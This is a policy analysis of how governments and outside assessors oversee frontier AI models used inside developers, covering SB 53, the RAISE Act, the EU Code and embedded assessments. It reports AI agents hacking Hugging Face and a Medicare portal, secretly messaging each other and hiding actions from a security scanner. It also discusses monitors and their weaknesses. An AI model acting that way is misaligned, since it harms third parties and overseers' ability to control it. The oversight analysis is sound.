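A government test shortly before release would have come too late for the research model, and might never have happened, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. The events of 2026 support his view, at least for hacking. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California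 to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI later asked the state to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation.

Testing also creates some of this danger, because testers remove safeguards and ask the models to carry out difficult attacks. Anthropic's incidents happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where Anthropic and the evaluator had both missed an open connection. Government institutes take on some of the same risk when they run models with reduced safeguards on their own machines.

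### What a developer hides and what it does not know

A developer may be silent about an incident because it is withholding information or because it has not noticed the incident. In three of the cases, the dates roughly separate these two kinds of silence.

OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began, and made this public a day later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Australia. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened, and the company disclosed it publicly six days after finding it. In all three cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened.

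Three cases are a small sample, and developers had some choice over what they published. OpenAI discussed the German wiki publicly only after a Reuters story, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported. On 16 October the company disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

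It is also hard to say when a company "knows" something. OpenAI knew in late May that its agents were sending each other messages and getting online if one engineer's observation is enough, but only in late July if the people able to stop an evaluation must understand what is happening. This gap can arise without anyone hiding anything, because one team may have a report that another team hasn't seen when it makes decisions. If an outside official had asked the July leaders about a message board, they could have given an honest answer that was wrong.

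The 29-day delay in the Medicare case is different because OpenAI's security team had written the incident down. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That could justify a few days, since a mistaken report could send a government after the wrong problem, but it is a weak reason for waiting four weeks while the portal was still online and the weakness still open. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform people with partial information. The Australian government then kept the matter from the public for another 14 days, and a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

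A duty to report promptly would have shortened those 29 days but not the 55 before them, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found. To shorten the earlier delay, a developer has to search its records, but searching makes it look worse than competitors that don't. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". The reply doesn't excuse the incidents, but the number partly reflects how thoroughly OpenAI has searched. It is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. Its total can be compared fairly with another developer's only if both have searched about as thoroughly.

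### Which records would have helped, and who could read them

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI already held records containing warning signs. These included the agents' messages and written reasoning, in which some agents noted that they were probably exceeding their task. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that unauthorised messages and complex cheating both became more common as training went on. A monitor reading the same text in May or June might have caught this, and the company has since put much more computing power into such monitoring.

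OpenAI also had much shorter records that an official could have read in an afternoon: its team's observation in late May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which came 14 and six days before the break-in began. Access to these records might not have been enough, since OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the systems far better, investigated the June alert and let the evaluation continue. But an official who was not responsible for the test schedule might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages.

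No American official appears to have had a routine right to see these records. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had not passed a law on how developers should report such incidents. A California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI had the transcript of the agent's work in the Medicare breach, and Services Australia had its portal's logs. The Australian government could read those logs without anyone's permission, and staff went through them once they knew what to look for. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked the investigation to examine why government systems missed the intrusion. The logs could have shown an intrusion in June, though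 they might not have revealed that the intruder was an AI agent or whose it was.

Reviewing Anthropic's transcripts earlier would have exposed its incidents sooner, and the earliest of them months sooner. The company found them within about a day of deciding to look. It acknowledges that monitoring the test logs live and checking the internet connections before the tests began would have helped. A government could have asked Anthropic or Irregular for the records, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect that a supposedly closed test was reaching real companies. Too little is public about the Google and Meta cases to say which records would have helped.

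Governments could not simply collect and read all the transcripts. OpenAI says its review uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the $10 million annual budget that the Associated Press reported for the American testing centre would last less than 20 days. An institute would have to rely on the developer's own searches and alerts, or on a sample of transcripts it chose itself. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Officials would then have records short enough to read, but they would still depend on the developer to log each incident.

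Legal power to demand records does not always produce them quickly. A group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI on 4 August to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion, and California served a subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's November complaint alleged OpenAI had responded with little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If the state's account is right, its investigators still lacked answers to their detailed questions four months after the attack.

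## Laws that require reports on internal use in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was in force throughout the attack on Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's very similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and some of them cover models that nobody outside the company can use.

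The testing institutes have no comparable right to be told about an unreleased model. But all three laws let developers decide much of what they tell officials, and when.

### Who must report in California

The enacted text, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training but not inference compute, so a company can get much better results from an existing model by running it longer without moving it closer to the threshold.

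A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model of that size, and must then report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without having to send the state any summaries of the risks from that use.

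The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

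Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain in it how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they review their assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The state sets no standard for judging these explanations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks.

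### The quarterly summary

A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count. For a model used only internally, the main scheduled report is a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A large developer must send this summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets and communicates in writing. Cal OES receives the summaries through a secure portal, described on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public can use the same portal to report incidents.

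The act does not specify what a summary must contain or how recent the assessment must be. A developer need not name its internal models, state how many employees use them or attach test results.

A developer can also use a model internally and announce it before the next quarterly report is due. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If reports fall due every 90 days, regardless of when developers start using new models, the chance that none falls due during a given 42-day period is 48 in 90, or 53%. In those cases, the state would learn of the model when the public did, unless the developer chose to send an update.

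Cal OES must restrict each summary to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot get it through a records request. The act expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Unless state lawyers find another basis for sharing them with the federal testing centre, the people best able to judge the summaries may never see them. Even incident reports may reach legislators with whatever the company calls a trade secret blacked out (CalMatters, 2025).

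### Incidents and employees

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The short report to Cal OES gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

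Only four kinds of incident qualify. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

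This is why a Cal OES official could tell legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. LawAI, a legal research group, found that three of the four categories did not apply. It thought the attack might have met parts of the fourth but doubted that it qualified. LawAI also called the threshold exceptionally high for a basic and undemanding reporting duty, since governments would presumably want such information before mass harm occurs.

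OpenAI's long-running model arguably came closer to the fourth category than the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It disguised its actions from a security scanner during ordinary internal use but told the user openly, so OpenAI could argue that it had deceived the scanner and not the company. The developer is the first to decide whether such an incident qualifies, and if it decides that the incident does not, officials may never learn that the question came up.

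Under a lower threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to Cal OES sooner. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to the Australian government. However, the act lists the bodies to which Cal OES may forward reports, and no foreign government is among them.

Information can also leave a company through its employees. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting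 channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and show the complaints to officers and directors every quarter.

Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who maintains a shared service and notices agents leaving each other notes in it might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but it is unclear what violation that engineer would be reporting.

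### New York and the European Union

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's law with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's law. It describes the RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, a month after it became law, so details of the final text may differ.

Kwon and Casper found the two state laws nearly identical on internal use, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register. But they found no whistleblower rules in the New York act, and the act applies only to models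 with some connection to the state.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 spells out how developers who sign it will meet them. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes their procedures in general terms. They also write a Model Report on each model, with detailed test results. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must cover how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models. That is close to what a regulator would have wanted to know about Mythos Preview in March. But developers don't have to write a Model Report until they place the model on the market, and until then regulators mainly have the framework.

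Incident reporting starts earlier under the Code, because signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. Kwon and Casper list serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that count. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face seems to fit that wording much more easily than California's. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report on the German wiki, which suggests that developers use the channel.

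| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | No quarterly summary |
| Report on an individual model | At release | At release | When placed on the market |
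| Critical or serious incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | At any stage of the model's life |
| Who decides that a model has changed enough to report | Developer | Developer | Developer |

### Which internal models count

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. It is often unclear which internal systems the laws cover, the checks are designed as if a system changes little between them, and regulators depend on developers' own accounts.

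Neither California nor New York specifies whether "extensively" depends on headcount, duration or reliance on the model's output. Three engineers letting a new model launch training runs for a month is probably more dangerous than a hundred engineers trying it for an afternoon, though it involves fewer people. California also does not define "internal use", so it is uncertain whether the phrase covers an agent taking a hacking test, as the OpenAI agents were doing in July.

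The EU's AI Act is harder to follow but may reach further. It applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which could include an internal tool, but for a general-purpose model it refers only to placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two provisions through one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start. Under this recital, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Most working internal models would fall under the Act, because engineers can't do much with a model until they connect it to tools and company systems. Developers might then have to write Model Reports for them.

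No one has tested this reading. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover a model used to speed up the development of commercial models, but a developer has an obvious reason to argue that it does.

### A model altered every day

Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a system that a company assesses in January, then updates every day through February by fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools and fitting it into new workflows. By March its capabilities may be very different, even though no single day's change was large.

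As a hypothetical example, suppose the model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when the developer files its summary on 1 January, and each day's changes raise that rate by 1% of its previous value. By 1 April, 90 days later, the rate is 20% × 1.01^90, or about 49%. The developer has promised to treat a gain of five percentage points as a substantial change. But it compares each day's version only with the previous day's, and the largest daily gain is about half a point, so it reports nothing and still keeps its promise.

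Measuring from the last reported version would largely solve this problem. The rate passes 25% on day 23, so the regulator would hear of the change 67 days before the next summary. The developer would not need to do any extra testing.

California's law is slightly weaker than Kwon and Casper describe. They treat the developer's own definition of a substantial change as a trigger for disclosure between quarterly summaries, but in the statute that definition governs the public reports due at release. For a model that stays internal, the developer sends "written updates, as appropriate", and decides for itself what is appropriate. The April summary might not disclose the change either, because a developer that has not repeated its assessment since January could accurately summarise an assessment of an earlier version of the model. If the developer knew how much the model had changed, that summary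 might breach the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone would have to discover the breach.

The European Code has a better trigger. Signatories must update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples are access to additional tools and an increase in inference compute. The provider still judges whether a change is material, so it could dismiss 90 small changes one at a time, but it would find it harder to overlook giving the model a new set of tools.

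### Regulators who must know what to ask for

A regulator could not notice the change on its own, because an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to probe it. The summaries that California and New York receive come without evaluation data, methods or logs, and neither state has a way to check them.

Even with stronger powers to demand information, officials would have to know which developer to ask. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could still run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it. European regulators, who can request further documents, have a milder version of the same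 problem.

New York's register helps regulators identify companies they don't already know about. It helps much less with well-known developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, because developers register themselves and not their internal models. For these companies, a short list of the models in internal use, with the date each model's internal use began, would be more useful, but neither California nor New York requires one.

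### What the summaries could contain

Charnock and colleagues propose information that developers could put into such reports. They divide it into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on benchmarks of AI research; share of internal inference compute that goes to internal models; areas where they are far ahead of public models |
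| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; results of attempts to fool the monitors; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; number and seniority of staff with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules |

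Many of these answers would be numbers or short statements that an official could compare from quarter to quarter. The share of training changes that a human reviews is perhaps the most valuable, because an unnoticed error in a training change can pass into the next model. A fall in that share would also roughly show how far a company has automated its research.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that demanding benchmarks take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may soon score too high for the results to mean much. To limit the burden, they propose new benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. That schedule would reveal the jump in the invented example by April, but the daily changes would go unnoticed until then because none of them is a major update.

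The list covers only models that do privileged work for the developer. A regulator that copied it would learn nothing about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face unless it added models in training or under evaluation.

### The first year in California

The Californian law requires Cal OES to produce an annual report from January 2027 with anonymised figures on critical safety incidents. It requires no such report on the summaries of internal use, so the public may never learn how many Cal OES received or how good they were.

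An early dispute over compliance concerned a released model. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company did not appear to have put them in place before release. The group could make this accusation because both the framework and the model were public, and outsiders would struggle to build a similar case about an internal model.

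*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a critical first step. In its account, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. It concludes that California needs to evaluate models better, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

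Judging by the first two recommendations, the checking of reports still seems weak, which fits what Kwon and Casper found in the text. The study's contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Proposed repairs

OpenAI's amendment, published on 22 August, would extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security controls and expose confidential information, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. They would also have to guard against models' attempts to evade internal controls throughout development. This covers the right stage, since the trouble in July came from models under test. But the amendment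 would only require monitoring, and unless legislators also lower the threshold for incidents, developers could keep most of what they find to themselves.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents the request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI's account is more careful. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented state rules but did not mention SB 53 by name, so the company may have changed its emphasis rather than reversed its position.

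Newsom's own recommendations, released on 18 November, go much further. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to report more incidents and prove that they can shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

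Some of the recommendations resemble SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut models down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The recommendations are not yet binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they take effect depends on the legislature and his successor.

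The main weakness here is that officials cannot check what a developer tells them, which independent testing would address. Illinois's SB 315 is the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. California has so far regulated auditors without requiring audits. The two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September create a register of auditors and a voluntary state credential, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are mandatory. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers may do business in California without an audit, though having one can reduce their legal liability.

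On 4 September, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. They made the request because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Cost, secrecy and state pre-emption

SB 53's present reporting duties are light. An incident report has four items, a summary condenses an assessment the company has already made, and the heavier duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI says it spends in two days searching its old logs. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics say the law's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. That objection is weak as a case against the present reporting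 duties, but it deserves more weight against independent testing at every stage, which would cost far more.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough, although it accepts that SB 53 legally binds developers to their own commitments. But developers write those commitments themselves, and one that fears a penalty can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

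The legislature justified secrecy by finding that publishing incident reports and risk assessments could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to keep descriptions of a company's weaknesses off the internet, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of summaries Cal OES receives or to leave its staff without clear authority to show a summary to a government AI expert.

The largest threat to these laws comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener called it outrageous to block state laws while doing nothing federally, though he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.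 Companies have a fair complaint about tracking different rules in 50 states. The near-identical wording in California and New York reduces this problem, and SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents.

OpenAI now describes state laws as a foundation for a national one, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress adopted California's current text for the whole country and barred states from going further, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and Illinois would lose its audits. A developer might then not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face to any American government.

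## Independent assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

California's officials receive summaries of internal use that they have no way to check, and New York's officials soon will too. Outsiders could check much more through an embedded assessment, in which they work inside a developer with access to its systems, logs, staff and documents. The assessors so far have come from private research organisations, so governments benefit only if somebody publishes or passes on what they learn.

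### What an assessor can see from inside

Most outside testers work through an external interface, sending a model requests over the internet and studying its replies. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests don't show which internal systems the model is connected to, how much of its activity the company monitors, or who responds when a monitor raises an alert.

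METR made the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Their paper comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. (Charnock also led the separate proposal on what developers should disclose.)

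Assessors inside a company can also examine the versions of a model that the developer saves during training. During one stage of training for OpenAI's earlier model o3, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. Other worrying behaviour can become hidden before release, because a model may stop writing out the reasoning behind it or learn to phrase that reasoning innocently. The developer's own tests can also miss problems. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the reward-seeking model Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

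Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the real attack, which began much earlier in development. That seems right, but embedded assessors might not have caught it either, since OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' messages and let the evaluation continue. Apollo also has an interest in the argument because it does this kind of work.

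Charnock and colleagues think that, for the most sensitive systems, an outside assessor working on site can be a smaller security risk than a remote tester. A remote tester needs login credentials that a thief could steal, while an assessor on site can use a company device that stays there. But assessors on site may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and staff who know this may censor themselves or move to channels the assessors can't read.

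Assessors also have to turn their access into findings that other people can rely on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem in September, after the companies had promised access, and asked how to make the results useful. METR and Redwood Research had already faced it when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

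### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and its assessors should settle before work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
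| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Until continuous work is feasible, on a schedule and after serious events |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
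| Who hears of serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board; a government body if these fail |

Continuous work is preferred because internal systems change quickly. A developer that chooses when to hold reviews may also invite assessors only when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the company time to prepare, and unannounced visits are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a managed laptop. Continuous work needs more people from a small pool of qualified organisations. Assessors may also become too friendly with the staff around them, so Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues outside the developer review the findings.

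Under the paper's proposal, a developer could correct factual errors in a report and remove sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Assessors would have the final say on the text and would tell readers whether any cuts affected the conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings and disclose only that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would have the most reason to use it when the findings were worst.

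Developers that agree to assessments take on some legal risk, because a court could demand an assessor's records, just as a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Governments come last in the proposed order of escalation. They would hear of particularly serious or unresolved concerns after other safeguards had failed, a step Charnock and colleagues describe as one for when the practice has matured. This order makes sense for a fault that the company can fix in a day, but it works less well when an agent may already be inside somebody else's network, because the board's discussions would take up time that the victim needs.

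### METR's earlier reviews

Before METR sent anyone to work at Anthropic, it reviewed the company's risk assessments, including the Pilot Sabotage Risk Report in 2025. METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at whole companies instead of one model at a time.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* put this approach into practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use and monitoring of AI. METR then considered whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without any human's knowledge or agreement. It looked at whether the agents were capable of this, whether they might try it, and whether the safeguards would stop them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of whether a release is planned, so it can cover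 models that government testers would never receive.

The four companies let METR publish that report without their approval, although the report left out some supporting context and did not mark every omission. METR had weaker rights when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

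METR and Redwood Research also each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions.

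### The September pledges and the November agreements

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside review team "ongoing access". The team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September.

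On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table combines terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have made public with OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Models and records | Staff | Publication |
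|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much detail | Unclear | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
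| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | After redaction |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only; selected tests and transcripts | Those OpenAI approves | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |

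Apollo Research has the broadest task of any single team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

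Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing but might not know what it was.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more direct limits on publication. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and may read the raw reasoning of an internal-only model. But Transluce may publish results only on models that OpenAI has released, so the public will not learn from this pilot how any internal-only model behaved. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

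METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, which matters because agents misbehaved during training before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, although he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

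### How far this is from employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so at least one participant agrees with the critics. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list.

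The leaders of OpenAI's July response missed early sightings of the agents' message board. An assessor who could read internal messages might have found them. If assessors could speak only to approved staff, they would have to ask the right person, and the company might not know who that was when it drew up the list of approved staff.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he is not a neutral observer, but he knew the earlier investigation well. Mother Jones makes many of the same criticisms, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

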